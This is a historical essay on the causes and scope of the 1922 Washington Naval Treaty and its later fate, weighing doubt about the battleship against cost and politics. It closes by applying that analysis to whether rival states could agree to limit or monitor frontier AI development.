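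The formula leaves out his reason because it rests on the assumption that a government sure of the battleship's future will buy the ships sooner or later, so at p = 1 it gives no gain from waiting. But a capital ship was valuable largely for what it could do against other capital ships. If the Americans and the Japanese also stopped building, Britain could keep its position relative to them without the sixteen or twenty ships that Churchill had wanted in February, and save their whole cost for as long as the holiday lasted.

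## The view that money and politics explain the treaty better than doubt does

Churchill could accept the holiday while still believing in the battleship, because rival states that all stopped building could save money without changing the balance between their fleets. Suppose two states have equal battle fleets, and each can add four capital ships for £38 million, the price of the four that the British cabinet authorised in July 1921. If both build, their fleets remain equal, and each has spent £38 million that it would have saved if neither had built.

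That saving does not depend on how useful a battleship is in war. Its usefulness matters when one state builds and the other does not. Let D be the value to a state of building alone, and assume that the other state loses the same amount. Both values of D in the table are invented.

| £ million | Useful ship (D = 50) | Decisive ship (D = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's saving if neither builds, compared with both building | 38 | 38 |
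| Gain to a state that builds alone | 12 | 462 |
| Loss to the state that kept its word | 50 | 500 |

An agreement that both sides keep saves the same amount of money whether the battleship is decisive or only useful, but if it is decisive, each side is far more tempted to cheat and suffers far more if the other does. If D were less than £38 million, neither state would want to build, and they would have nothing to negotiate. A government that had wholly given up on the battleship would therefore have had little need for a treaty about it.

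Cheating also depends on secrecy. Let q be the chance that the other state notices the new ships in time to match them, in which case the cheat has spent £38 million for nothing. On average the cheat gains (1 − q)D − 38. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once q is above 0.24 with the useful ship, or above about 0.92 with the decisive ship. Governments could probably detect new capital ships reliably enough to meet even the higher threshold in 1921, because each ship took about three years to build and few yards could build one.

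The real navies were not equal, and a race would have changed the ratio between them. The historian Thomas Buckley, in his chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), gives an estimate that completing all three building programmes would have left the United States, Britain and Japan with capital-ship tonnage in the ratio 10:11:9 by 1928. By that estimate, Japan would have done much better by racing than by accepting 10:10:6. But each government had reason to doubt that it would finish its programme. Japan was short of money, the British cabinet did not want to pay, and Harding could not count on Congress.

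### What the historians hold

Harold and Margaret Sprout published the first serious history of the conference in 1940. They wrote that submarines and aircraft had raised questions about the battle fleet's future, and Gamble quotes their remark that only "incurable optimists and hopeless reactionaries" thought the submarine had been beaten for good. But they attributed Britain's acceptance of equality to its depressed economy, which could not bear the cost of an open competition.

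Stephen Roskill, who wrote the standard account of British naval policy between the wars, noted that witnesses who doubted the capital ship had impressed Bonar Law, Geddes and Horne. But he thought that their committee's divided report left matters "very much where they were".

Ernest May notes in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that the histories written around 1970, including those of Roskill, Buckley and Roger Dingman, all emphasised domestic politics. In Buckley's account, the American public cared more about tax relief than about preventing war. Fifteen of the sixteen capital ships in the 1916 programme were still unfinished in the autumn of 1921, ranging from 4 to 86 per cent complete. Harding's administration seriously doubted that Congress would pay to finish them.

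Buckley sets out five courses open to Harding. He could finish the ships and fortify the Pacific islands, or finish the ships and do nothing more. He could abandon them without asking for anything in return. He could join the Anglo-Japanese alliance, which the Senate would never have accepted. Or he could offer to stop building if Britain and Japan also stopped and gave up their alliance. The last course let him exchange ships that Congress might never have funded for naval equality with Britain and a limit on Japan's fleet, which was a good bargain whether or not bombers could sink battleships.

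In *Power in the Pacific* (1976), Dingman rejected the suggestion that the negotiators limited battleships because they thought them obsolete, writing that "precisely the opposite was true". He argued that Harding shaped the American proposal mainly for domestic reasons, and that Lloyd George wanted a naval settlement to hold his coalition together while he dealt with Ireland. In a later, less absolute summary for the U.S. Naval Institute, Dingman wrote that "fresh naval doubts opened statesmen's ears" to the idea of limits, but that the statesmen sent negotiators to Washington for political advantage at home.

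Gamble objects that the Royal Navy had such deep roots in British political life that leaders would have been unlikely to sacrifice it for political convenience unless they had already lost confidence in the dreadnought. This objection is weaker because the lead Lloyd George gave up was expensive to keep. By 1921 Britain would have had to spend heavily just to stay level with the Americans, and equality by treaty was cheaper.

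Dingman also cites Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* for a later dispute among theorists. Some thought that reasonable people with technical knowledge could limit arms without also settling the political conflicts behind them, while others thought governments had to do both at the same time. Neither position depends on doubts about the weapon being limited.

### Did the treaty only confirm choices already made?

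Matthew Costlow, an analyst at an American defence think tank, takes the political explanation furthest. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (2022), he argues that governments usually sign arms agreements to confirm limits they have already chosen for their own reasons. Britain had adopted its ten-year rule in 1919, and Congress wanted to balance the budget and please the peace movement. In Japan, Katō Tomosaburō, who had designed the eight-eight fleet, said on hearing of the American invitation that there was "no chance" of building it and that he wanted to scrap the plan. Costlow also calls capital ships the "ultimate symbols of military power" of their day, so in his account the powers limited a weapon they still prized.

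Japan fits this argument best and Britain worst, because the British cabinet authorised four new ships less than four months before Hughes spoke. Bruce Berkowitz made a stronger version of the argument, that the treaty might have been irrelevant because the powers would not have built the ships anyway. In reply, John Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer, points out that most of those involved expected an agreement that would let building continue. The American General Board wanted to complete the 1916 programme. The British government was resigned to building at least eight and perhaps twelve new capital ships. The Japanese navy had considered cutting its plan to eight battleships and four or six battlecruisers.

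Few of the leaders expected such a drastic agreement. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept the American plan. Lloyd George, busy with Ireland and pessimistic about the conference, stayed in London, and his secretary wrote in her diary that he "loathes the idea" of going. Britain had already been short of money in 1919, when its two attempts at a naval agreement with the United States failed.

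Lack of money therefore explains why the three governments wanted an agreement better than it explains why they agreed to so much. American politics helps explain the extent of the agreement. Harding told his secretaries of state and the navy that the opening offer had to convince the country of his good faith, so that Congress would support the administration if the other powers refused. According to Dingman, he wanted the offer to be "sufficiently drastic" to do this.

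### Signs that governments still valued the battleship

Harding meant to build if the offer failed. A month before the conference he told a friendly journalist that he would "talk sweetly and patiently" to the other powers at first, but that if they wanted a race, the United States would race. On 12 October 1921, almost three months after American bombers sank the Ostfriesland, Lodge dined with him at the White House and recorded that the president felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built". Any doubts Harding had about capital ships did not stop him wanting to build more of them.

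The admirals of all three countries agreed with him about the ships. In Britain, Vice-Admiral Sir Osmond Brock, the deputy chief of the naval staff, argued that if the Americans had capital ships and Britain had none, "America will defeat Great Britain". Beatty had said he would resign rather than be First Sea Lord when Britain surrendered its supremacy. The Japanese navy considered seven-tenths of American strength essential. But the politicians overruled all three navies, so the admirals' advice is poor evidence of what the politicians believed. When Senator James Reed told the Senate that the treaty would leave the United States helpless before the British navy, Lodge replied that the delegates, not the naval experts, had made the treaty, according to the Evening Post's *America's Navy* (1922).

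The dispute over the ratio is better evidence, because governments as well as navies fought over it. On the eve of the conference, Japan's naval leaders had decided that they could give up most of the eight-eight fleet if they got seven-tenths. They cared more about the proportion than the number, as one would expect from the example of the two states. When the Americans held out for six-tenths, Katō Tomosaburō consulted the navy's leaders in Tokyo. In a reply quoted by Costlow, they called seven-tenths "absolutely mandatory" but the success of the conference "absolutely imperative", and they gave way because Japan could not win the race that would follow a breakdown. Katō Tomosaburō thought that the ratio helped Japan by tying down two stronger powers, but his more militant colleague Katō Kanji wept and shouted that war with America had begun.

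France asked for as many battleships as Japan and more than Italy, but gave way because it had neither the money nor a building programme to bargain with. Its claim could have been mostly a matter of pride. Japan's claim was more practical because its planners had worked out what they would need in a battle with the American fleet.

The Mutsu is the most useful case, because the cost of building it mattered so little. The ship was almost finished when the conference opened, and Japan hurried to complete it. By then scrapping it would have saved little more than its running costs, so Japan's main question was whether the ship was worth having. Japan refused to give it up, and the other two powers insisted on compensation. An American naval writer named Gardiner gave the tonnages in an article of April 1922, Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922):

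| Power | Kept, finished or built | Scrapped instead |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutsu, 33,800 tons | Settsu, 20,800 tons |
| United States | Colorado and West Virginia, 32,600 tons each | Delaware and North Dakota, 20,000 tons each |
| Britain | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax and Centurion, 91,500 tons together |

Pride partly explains Japan's refusal, since the public had paid for much of the Mutsu by subscription, but it does not explain why the Americans and the British wanted two modern ships each in return. Britain agreed to lose 91,500 tons of older ships in exchange for at most 70,000 tons of new ones. On 10 December the British cabinet had demanded an absolute holiday, but once Japan had kept the Mutsu, ministers who disliked buying battleships accepted two new ones, which became the Nelson and the Rodney. Maurer thinks Britain got them more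 through Japan's stubbornness than through Beatty's efforts.

The two ships were expensive. In an October 1922 article that Underwood reprinted, an American newspaper put the price at $40 million each and complained that they would tip the balance in capital ships back towards Britain.

According to Gardiner, the powers found some of the scrapping easy because more than half of the 1,645,810 tons they were to destroy was in ships mostly too old, too slow or too weakly armed for a modern battle fleet. Some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of fifteen of the seventeen American battleships on his list. Newer battleships had made these ships obsolete, so a government could give them up cheerfully without doubting the battleship itself. This does not explain the scrapping of the unfinished ships, which would have been among the best in the three fleets.

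### Which decisions came before the sinking

Most of the decisions that led to the conference were made before the Ostfriesland sank on 21 July 1921. On 3 January the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee took up Borah's resolution for a 50 per cent cut in naval building (Morning Oregonian, 1921). By 20 January it had approved an amended version that called for a treaty with Britain and Japan (Evening Post, *Reduction of Programmes*, 1921). By 30 May the whole Senate had unanimously passed Borah's proposal for a conference, and Lloyd George told the House of Commons that he had noticed the vote but had not yet received an invitation (Hansard, 1921). The Navy Department's letter inviting guests to watch the bombing is dated 11 June (Congressional Record, 1921).

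The British government was also moving towards a conference by then. Gamble shows that on 30 May the cabinet decided to ask Harding to call a meeting of the Pacific powers. On 11 July Lloyd George told the Empire's prime ministers about Harding's own invitation, and nobody suggested refusing it. The cabinet authorised its four capital ships on 20 July, the day the Americans began bombing the Ostfriesland.

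The sinking therefore did not cause the conference, but it could have affected the terms, because Hughes's proposal to stop all building, Lloyd George's support for the ten-year holiday and the final ratio all came afterwards. The dates are also not evidence against the role of the older doubts, which went back to the submarine campaign and to Scott's letters before the war.

In his opening speech, Hughes argued that one building programme leads to another, and he proposed capital-ship tonnage as the measure of naval strength. He did not rest his case on the battleship's obsolescence, though one might expect the American leaders to have mentioned the tests if the tests had influenced the terms. But Hughes would have had a good reason to keep quiet about any doubts. He was offering to scrap thirty American capital ships and wanted the other powers to match the sacrifice, so he could hardly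 tell them that the ships might soon be worthless.

Senators who supported the treaty had no such reason to keep quiet when the Senate debated it in March 1922. They could have told anxious voters that the country was giving up an outdated weapon. Instead, on the last day of the debate, Borah said that public opinion was the "real author" of the conference, according to the Congressional Record (1922). He estimated that the treaty would save the United States between $50 million and $200 million. Hiram Johnson of California supported the limits on ships but worried about the ban on new Pacific bases. Joseph France of Maryland, who cast the only vote against the treaty, wanted to finish the 1916 programme and have the most powerful navy in the world.

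None of the three mentioned the bombing tests. Borah came closest to calling the battleship outdated when he complained that the powers had left "the great instruments of modern sea warfare" unlimited, except for aircraft carriers. His main example was the submarine. But he was arguing that the treaty did too little, not that the country could safely give up battleships.

The senators' silence about the tests is only weak evidence against the idea that doubt persuaded them, because supporters hardly needed to argue. Buckley describes the debate as shallow and largely uninformed. Lodge, who was also the majority leader, got the treaty through in a few days. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it without hearing from any naval officers, although Johnson had asked for experts.

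### Doubt and economy together

Gamble's defenders could accept most of this and reply that doubt and economy worked together, as they probably did for Lloyd George. Borah had also combined them before the tests. According to a cable in Papers Past, he asked what sort of navy the country needed and, in the same speech, called the cost of completing the capital ships prohibitive. Dingman conceded roughly as much when he wrote that doubts had made statesmen more willing to listen.

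Japan comes close to separating the two causes, because its government was short of money but showed little sign of doubting the battleship. Its naval leaders still planned to win a war with battleships, and their insistence on a seven-tenths ratio makes no sense otherwise. Yet lack of money was enough to make Katō Tomosaburō ready to abandon the eight-eight fleet before the conference met.

Money and politics influenced Britain, but so did doubts about the battleship, so the best evidence would be a minister's private opinion on whether he would want the ships if somebody else paid. Lloyd George nearly faced that choice in 1921, when he allowed the first money for the four ships on condition that the Dominions contributed. In July the Australian prime minister, William Hughes, proposed that they share the cost of imperial defence in proportion to their white populations, but Arthur Meighen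 of Canada refused. Lloyd George's condition suggests that he objected mainly to the cost, unless he set it because he expected the Dominions to refuse. But in November he was willing to subsidise idle shipyards rather than build battleships, though he gave world peace as his reason.

The powers ordered new battleships when money became easier to find, even though aircraft were a much greater threat to them than in 1921. If doubt had been the main reason for the limits, the powers should have become less interested in battleships as aircraft improved. In 1930, during the Depression, they agreed to put off building replacements until the end of 1936. Dingman explains in his U.S. Naval Institute article that by the mid-1930s political leaders had come to see government spending, even on warships, as a way to revive the economy. Japan walked out of the naval talks in January 1936, the limits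 lapsed, and the powers went back to building capital ships, including Japan's Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built. The danger of war had also grown, so the powers had more than one reason to build.

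## Which weapons the treaty limited and which it left free

The negotiators at Washington capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and they set no limits on aircraft. This appears to support the view that doubts about the battleship made governments more willing to limit it. Governments that expected submarines and aircraft to replace the battleship would have accepted limits on it while staying free to build the newer weapons. At least one American official thought similarly. According to Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, thought that his country should be the last to propose limits on new kinds of weapon.

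Roosevelt helped devise the American plan, but it did not follow that advice. Hughes proposed tonnage limits in the ratio 5:5:3 for every type of warship, including submarines. Most of the gaps in the treaty therefore exist because the delegates tried to agree on limits and failed, for reasons that varied by weapon.

### Submarines

Britain wanted to abolish the submarine. An American officer, Captain Schofield, had proposed this in an August 1921 draft for the General Board. He argued that abolition would hardly change the navies' relative strength and would save the cost of anti-submarine vessels. But Captain Bemis, of the U.S. Navy's submarine section, thought abolition impossible, because a country fighting for its life would treat a treaty as a "scrap of paper". Captain Cannon, on Roosevelt's staff, considered submarines essential for defending the American islands in the Pacific.

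On 22 December Lord Lee, the First Lord of the Admiralty, offered to scrap Britain's entire submarine fleet of 80,000 tons, which he called the largest in the world, if the other powers scrapped theirs. He argued that submarines were really useful only for destroying commerce. The British delegates said that Germany had kept an average of no more than nine or ten submarines at work near the British coast, and that Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with them.

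No other delegation supported him. Albert Sarraut of France called the submarine a defensive weapon for countries without many battleships, and said that France needed it all the more after accepting a low limit on capital ships. Masanao Hanihara of Japan said it was cheap and effective for an island country, and added that any weapon could become illegitimate if used without restraint. The Italians thought that five navies could not settle a question that concerned so many other countries. Hughes closed the debate on abolition two days later and turned to tonnage.

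| Power | Hughes's first plan (tons) | British counter-proposal (tons) | Hughes's compromise, 24 December (tons) | Response to the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 | Proposed it |
| Britain | 90,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 | Accepted |
| Japan | 54,000 | 27,000 | 31,452 | Wanted 54,000 |
| France | Left open | None | 31,391 | Wanted 90,000 |
| Italy | Left open | None | 21,000 | Wanted equality with France |

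Lee had complained that Hughes's first plan would allow the powers to enlarge their submarine fleets. Douglas notes that the British and the Americans were also measuring submarines differently, the British by surface displacement and the Americans by the larger submerged displacement.

On 28 December the French delegation announced that its government would not accept less than 90,000 tons of submarines. Balfour asked why 175,000 tons of capital ships should need so many submarines to scout for and protect them, and concluded that France meant to use the submarines against merchant ships. He said that in that case Britain would accept no limit on the vessels it needed to fight submarines. The delegates accepted that day that they could not agree.

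Attempts to limit submarines failed because the powers wanted them for different purposes. Counting submarines was not the obstacle, since arguments over how to weigh them were easy to resolve and nobody could pass one off as a merchant ship. Hughes had based the capital-ship ratio on existing fleets, which produced figures the three largest navies could accept. The same method would have held France to about a third of what it wanted in submarines.

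France's behaviour fits the view that governments keep the weapons they believe in, but Britain's does not. Britain wanted to abolish the submarine because the German campaign of 1917 had nearly succeeded, not because it thought submarines obsolete. A government can be eager to limit an effective weapon if it expects its rivals to gain more from it.

The delegates failed to limit the number of submarines, so they tried to restrict how navies could use them. Elihu Root, an American delegate and former secretary of state, presented three resolutions. They restated the law on searching, seizing and destroying merchant ships, prohibited the use of submarines as commerce destroyers, and outlawed unrestricted submarine warfare. The powers would punish violations as piracy. Admiral de Bon of France wanted jurists to study the text, and Root replied that he would not let "a committee of lawyers"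 bury it. Lee then read an article in which, he said, a French officer named Castex had justified the German campaign. De Bon repudiated the article on behalf of the French navy.

The five powers put the Root rules into a separate treaty, which never took effect because France did not ratify it. Admiral William Pratt, who had worked on the American proposals with Roosevelt, compared the rules to Prohibition and wrote that they were "made to be broken". He had good grounds for this, because a submarine that surfaced to warn its victim was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship (Lamberth and Scharre, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*). The powers adopted similar rules in 1930, but Germany and the United States fought unrestricted submarine campaigns in the Second World War.

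### Cruisers and carriers

The treaty restricted the size of cruisers and their guns but not how many Britain could build, largely because it left submarines free. In 1930 Churchill disclosed to the House of Commons a secret message he had sent to Balfour, insisting on absolute freedom to build vessels of under about 10,000 tons if submarines were not abolished. He wrote that the cabinet would hold to this "even at the cost of a complete rupture".

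Britain wanted cruisers for an old job, protecting trade, and nobody in 1921 regarded them as a new invention that might replace the battleship. The decision to leave cruisers free is therefore weak evidence that governments were keeping their options open on future weapons.

After the conference, construction of cruisers and submarines "surged ahead", according to the Naval Submarine League. Navies also began building up to the 10,000-ton limit. The Spectator's *The Abolition of Battleships* (1930) complained that in naval competition a permitted maximum always becomes a minimum. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits, but failed mainly because the Americans and the British could not agree on cruisers. The British wanted more cruisers partly because France was building so many submarines.

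The aircraft carrier is harder to reconcile with the idea that the powers limited the weapons they doubted. Carriers were promising in 1921 because they would take aircraft beyond the range of shore bases, yet the treaty capped both their size and their total tonnage. Pratt, at least, saw the carrier's importance as a reason to limit it. He ranked carrier tonnage second only to capital-ship tonnage among the subjects before the conference, and he wanted to settle it before the quarrel over submarines could spoil the chance of agreement.

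The powers also needed the carrier rules to protect the limits on capital ships. A carrier could not have guns larger than 8 inches, and could have at most ten larger than 6 inches. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that these limits were meant to stop a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

The carrier limits arguably required almost no sacrifice at the time. The United States was allowed 135,000 tons of carriers and had not yet finished one. Under Article VIII of the treaty, in the text published by His Majesty's Stationery Office, all carriers existing or under construction on 12 November 1921 counted as "experimental" and could be replaced at any age. Later carriers came under the same twenty-year rule as capital ships. A navy could therefore learn the faults of its earliest carriers and replace them early, as long as it stayed within its total tonnage.

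This was a sensible way to limit a weapon whose best form nobody yet knew. The ceilings eventually constrained the United States, which by the mid-1930s had only about 15,000 tons left and designed the carrier Wasp to fit. The treaty also helped carriers develop, because under it the Americans converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, and the Japanese converted the Akagi and the Kaga. Some of the carrier's later success therefore resulted from the treaty, so that success is not reliable evidence of what the delegates believed in 1921.

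### Aircraft

The conference referred the question of aircraft to a committee of experts. Aviation Week (1922) published its report on limiting the "Numbers, Character and Use" of aircraft. The experts recommended no limits. According to a cable in Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921), they could not say how many military aeroplanes each country should have, because it was impossible to limit the number of peacetime aeroplanes that "could easily be converted into war machines". They also thought a wider conference should decide the rules for using aircraft in war.

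Later negotiations suggest that this difficulty was real, although governments that expected much of aircraft would have welcomed a technical excuse to leave them alone. A dozen years after Washington, even governments that wanted to get rid of bombers had found no way to do it without controlling airliners. In 1933 governments at the disarmament conference in Geneva were discussing whether to abolish air forces and bombing. Taranaki Daily News' *Regulation of Aviation* (1933) reported that, under the proposal before them, abolition required international control of civil aviation. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that the United States found such control neither feasible nor desirable because of its geography.

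Uncertainty about the future of aircraft mattered too. During talks on air forces in April 1927, delegates felt that countries should commit themselves for only five years because aviation was changing so quickly, according to Gisborne Times' *Limited Air Forces* (1927). A limit on battleships was attractive to a government unsure whether they would last, because it could keep its options open by not buying them yet. But if it was unsure how good aircraft would become, keeping its options open meant preserving its right to buy them.

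### Battleships and airliners

Perhaps the powers limited the weapons they could check. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states need both a reason to want a limit and a practical way to keep it. They think arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable militarily, which is close to Gamble's reasoning about the battleship. But they also consider whether the rule is clear, whether states can verify that others obey it, and how many countries have to agree.

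Verification can itself be dangerous. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off. A state has to show its rival that it is keeping the agreement, but the information it reveals may expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely show, the two states cannot agree, even if both would be better off without the weapon.

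In the example of two equal states, cheating with a decisive ship stops being worthwhile only when the chance of detection rises above about 92 per cent. Suppose a government can offer such assurance only by admitting inspectors. The agreement saves it £38 million, so it gains overall only if what the inspectors learn does it less than £38 million of harm. With the merely useful ship, a 24 per cent chance of detection is enough, so fewer inspections are needed. Limits on a more valuable weapon are therefore harder to verify, because each side needs to see more and is likely to suffer more harm from being inspected.

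The powers could count each other's battleships under construction without exposing many military secrets. A battleship's hull was some 600 feet long or more and stood in a known shipyard for many months before launching, so a naval attaché, a newspaper reader or a rival armour manufacturer could learn that it existed. The dates, displacement and dimensions that each power had to report were enough to count the ship, but they revealed nothing about the arrangement of the armour, the underwater protection or the equipment for aiming the guns, which were the secrets most useful to an enemy.

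The powers evidently found this sufficient. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators of any interwar naval treaty had considered an inspection body. They relied on good faith and on the understanding that if one party broke the treaty, the others could regard themselves as free of it.

The number of ships was easier to check than their size or guns, because a government could hide a thousand tons or a couple of inches of calibre but would have struggled to hide an extra battleship. In 1936, when the damaged Italian cruiser Gorizia docked at Gibraltar, the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. After the treaties had lapsed, Japan built the Yamato behind screens, and the American navy did not learn the true size of its guns until late in the war.

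*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, is about telling military uses of a technology from civilian ones. They argue that almost every technology has both, so having both does not by itself prevent agreement. The prospects for agreement depend on how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Limits are hardest to reach when the uses look alike and the technology is in use everywhere, because inspectors then need to look closely, and doing so exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

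A battleship had no civilian use. Merchant ships could carry guns, but Article XIV of the treaty banned any peacetime preparation for arming them, except strengthening the decks to take guns of up to 6 inches, and no number of liners fitted this way would have amounted to a battle fleet.

Airliners in 1921 were much harder to deal with, because several of the early ones were versions of wartime bombers. Inspectors at an aerodrome could count the aircraft but would not know how many the owner could turn into bombers in a month, since the bomb racks and sights could be stored elsewhere. To find out, they would have to visit factories, engine works and stores all over the country, and would learn how fast the country could expand its air force in a war. The alternative was to limit airliners too and give up some of the benefits of air travel.

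Governments did accept such inspection when they had no choice. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having military aircraft, and Allied commissions went into the country to check that it complied. But the United States and Britain had opposed international supervision of arms limits in general at Versailles, and no victor at Washington offered to open its own factories to inspectors.

Speaking at Geneva in February 1932, Gibson said that the Washington treaty had dealt with armaments at their "most threatening, and [their] most conspicuous point" (*Address Delivered by the Honorable Hugh S. Gibson*, 1932). He had an interest in praising an American achievement, but "conspicuous" was accurate, and he would hardly have called the weapon threatening if he thought his country had traded away an outdated one.

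### London, 1930

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the powers limited cruisers and submarines, whose value they did not doubt. This suggests that doubt was not why they had limited battleships in 1922. Britain could have 339,000 tons of cruisers, the United States 323,500 and Japan 208,850, and each could have 52,700 tons of submarines. An escape clause allowed the three to exceed their totals if another country's building threatened them. France and Italy accepted none of these totals, but all five powers agreed that no submarine should normally exceed 2,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 5.1 inches.

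Cruisers and submarines were no less useful than they had been in 1922, and political change, not doubt about their value, made it possible to limit them. The Naval Submarine League attributes the agreement to better relations between Britain and the United States, which had come to accept that they needed different kinds of ships. The British Admiralty had reduced its demand from seventy cruisers to fifty. The United States now joined Britain in favouring the abolition of submarines, partly because it saw Japan rather than Britain as its main rival. Japan opposed abolition but gained equality in submarines.

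| Weapon | Easy to count and tell from civilian goods? | Total limited in 1922? | Total limited in 1930? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft carriers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cruisers | Yes | No | Yes, for three powers |
| Submarines | Yes | No | Yes, for three powers |
| Aircraft | No | No | No |

The doubt theory fits the 1922 treaty quite well, with the carrier as its one clear failure, but it does not fit the 1930 treaty. Ease of counting cannot explain why the 1922 treaty left cruisers and submarines free, but by 1930 it exactly separates the limited weapons from the unlimited one. The cases are few, and the fate of cruisers was tied to that of submarines, so this pattern is far from proof. The most natural reading is that the powers could limit a weapon only if it was countable, and politics then determined whether they did. A defender of the doubt theory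 could fairly add that nobody expected cruisers to decide a war, so the 1930 treaty does not show that states will limit a weapon they think decisive.

The London conference also tested how little governments valued the battleship. In January 1930 The Spectator called on Britain to abolish its battleships whatever the United States did. It argued that battleships were useful only for fighting other battleships, so no country would be less safe if they all disappeared. The magazine drew on articles by Richmond, who had pointed out that British motor boats on the lakes of East Africa had been capital ships for their purpose, because the enemy there had nothing stronger. Richmond wanted battleships shrunk to the size of cruisers.

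By then aircraft had had almost nine years to improve since the sinking of the Ostfriesland. The governments agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, under Article 1 of NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to give up nine older capital ships between them, but they kept the rest and the right to build replacements later. If the governments had privately given up on the battleship, they could have abolished it, which would have pleased the public and saved more money than any postponement. Their refusal to do so counts against the idea that they thought the battleship was finished. Postponement is what one would expect if they were short of money, or if they were still unsure and saw an advantage in waiting.

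### The end of the limits

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty (Gerard 1974, *Weapons Innovations and Arms Control*). At the London talks that opened a year later, it demanded equality in every type of ship and would not discuss anything else until Britain and the United States agreed. They refused, and Japan walked out. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Japanese had come to see the ratio as a symbol of Western dominance, and their leaders thought, probably correctly, that the treaties would hinder their plans for an empire.

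Battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922, and the powers remaining in the treaty system agreed to tell one another more. In a new treaty that year, they promised to exchange their building programmes annually and to give the details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel. They also limited the size of ships and guns, but no longer limited the number of ships. Easy verification had made the limits workable, but a government that wanted to leave the system could still do so.

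Doubt about the battleship did not keep the limits in place either. The building holiday expired on 31 December 1936, and Britain laid down two battleships the next day, including the Prince of Wales.

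## The view that a technology seen as decisive resists limits, applied to frontier AI

If governments limited the battleship partly because they doubted it, they should find it harder to limit a technology they are growing more confident in. For frontier AI, the argument starts from the belief that the country with the best AI may win the contest between the great powers. The leading country would then lose the most from a limit, because it expects to win without one. It can also foresee that its rival would gain the most by accepting the limit and secretly breaking it, since that may be the rival's best chance of overtaking. The two would therefore never find terms that both accept.

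### Military value and horror

The historical support for this argument comes from studies of which weapons states have agreed to limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present. They think governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to stability, and that military value matters most to whether states want a limit at all. They build on the work of the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who also think a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the main obstacle to regulating it.

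The clearest comparison is between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, but the states that have them keep them because they give a decisive advantage. Chemical weapons are also useful, if only because they force enemy troops to fight in gas masks, yet most states have given up using them. States can therefore accept limits on a useful weapon, as long as they do not think it decisive.

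Two older cases support the same conclusion. In 1139 Pope Innocent II renewed a ban on using the crossbow against Christians, but European armies were using it widely by the end of the century. In Japan, by contrast, the Tokugawa government all but gave up firearms for some 250 years. It began restricting gunmaking in 1607, after ending a long period of civil war, so it probably had little fear that a domestic rival would gain from its restraint.

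This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge a weapon's value partly by how armies later used it, and states had little chance to learn the value of weapons they abandoned early. Scharre and Lamberth also attribute the Washington treaty to the wish to avoid a costly arms race, and do not list it as a case of states giving up something they thought useless.

They published their report in October 2022, when AI was far less capable, and it dealt with military uses rather than superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive task). They thought a ban on all military AI would be as impractical as a ban on industrialisation would have been in the late nineteenth century, though states might agree to limit particular uses. They also warned that armed forces saw AI as "game-changing", and that this belief could make states unwilling to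 accept limits even if it was wrong.

### Why a leader might refuse to be monitored

A government that rejects a limit on its AI might still agree to let others see what it is building. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers such an agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and let a joint body monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, and each would gain only some warning of what the other was doing.

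Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks such a bargain is plausible if three conditions hold: both countries expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from being surprised outweighs the benefit of secrecy. If a large lead would give a durable and decisive advantage, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the country ahead would have no incentive to accept it, because any warning would help its rival respond. Daley argues that the prospects for even a modest agreement depend on whether governments expect AI to give such an advantage, though he does not claim that it will.

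He also thinks monitoring could become harder to agree on as it improves. Building on Coe and Vaynman's point that inspection exposes secrets, he describes a cycle that begins when a government restricts access because it fears spying. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because it can extract more secrets from the same data. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about other things, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspection.

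### Whether a confident leader would refuse every bargain

Even a leader that expects to win might prefer a good enough bargain to a race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100, that each country loses 10 by racing, and that both think the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 70 to the leader and 10 to the follower. An agreement that guaranteed the leader anything between 70 and 90, and the follower the rest, would leave both better off than racing would.

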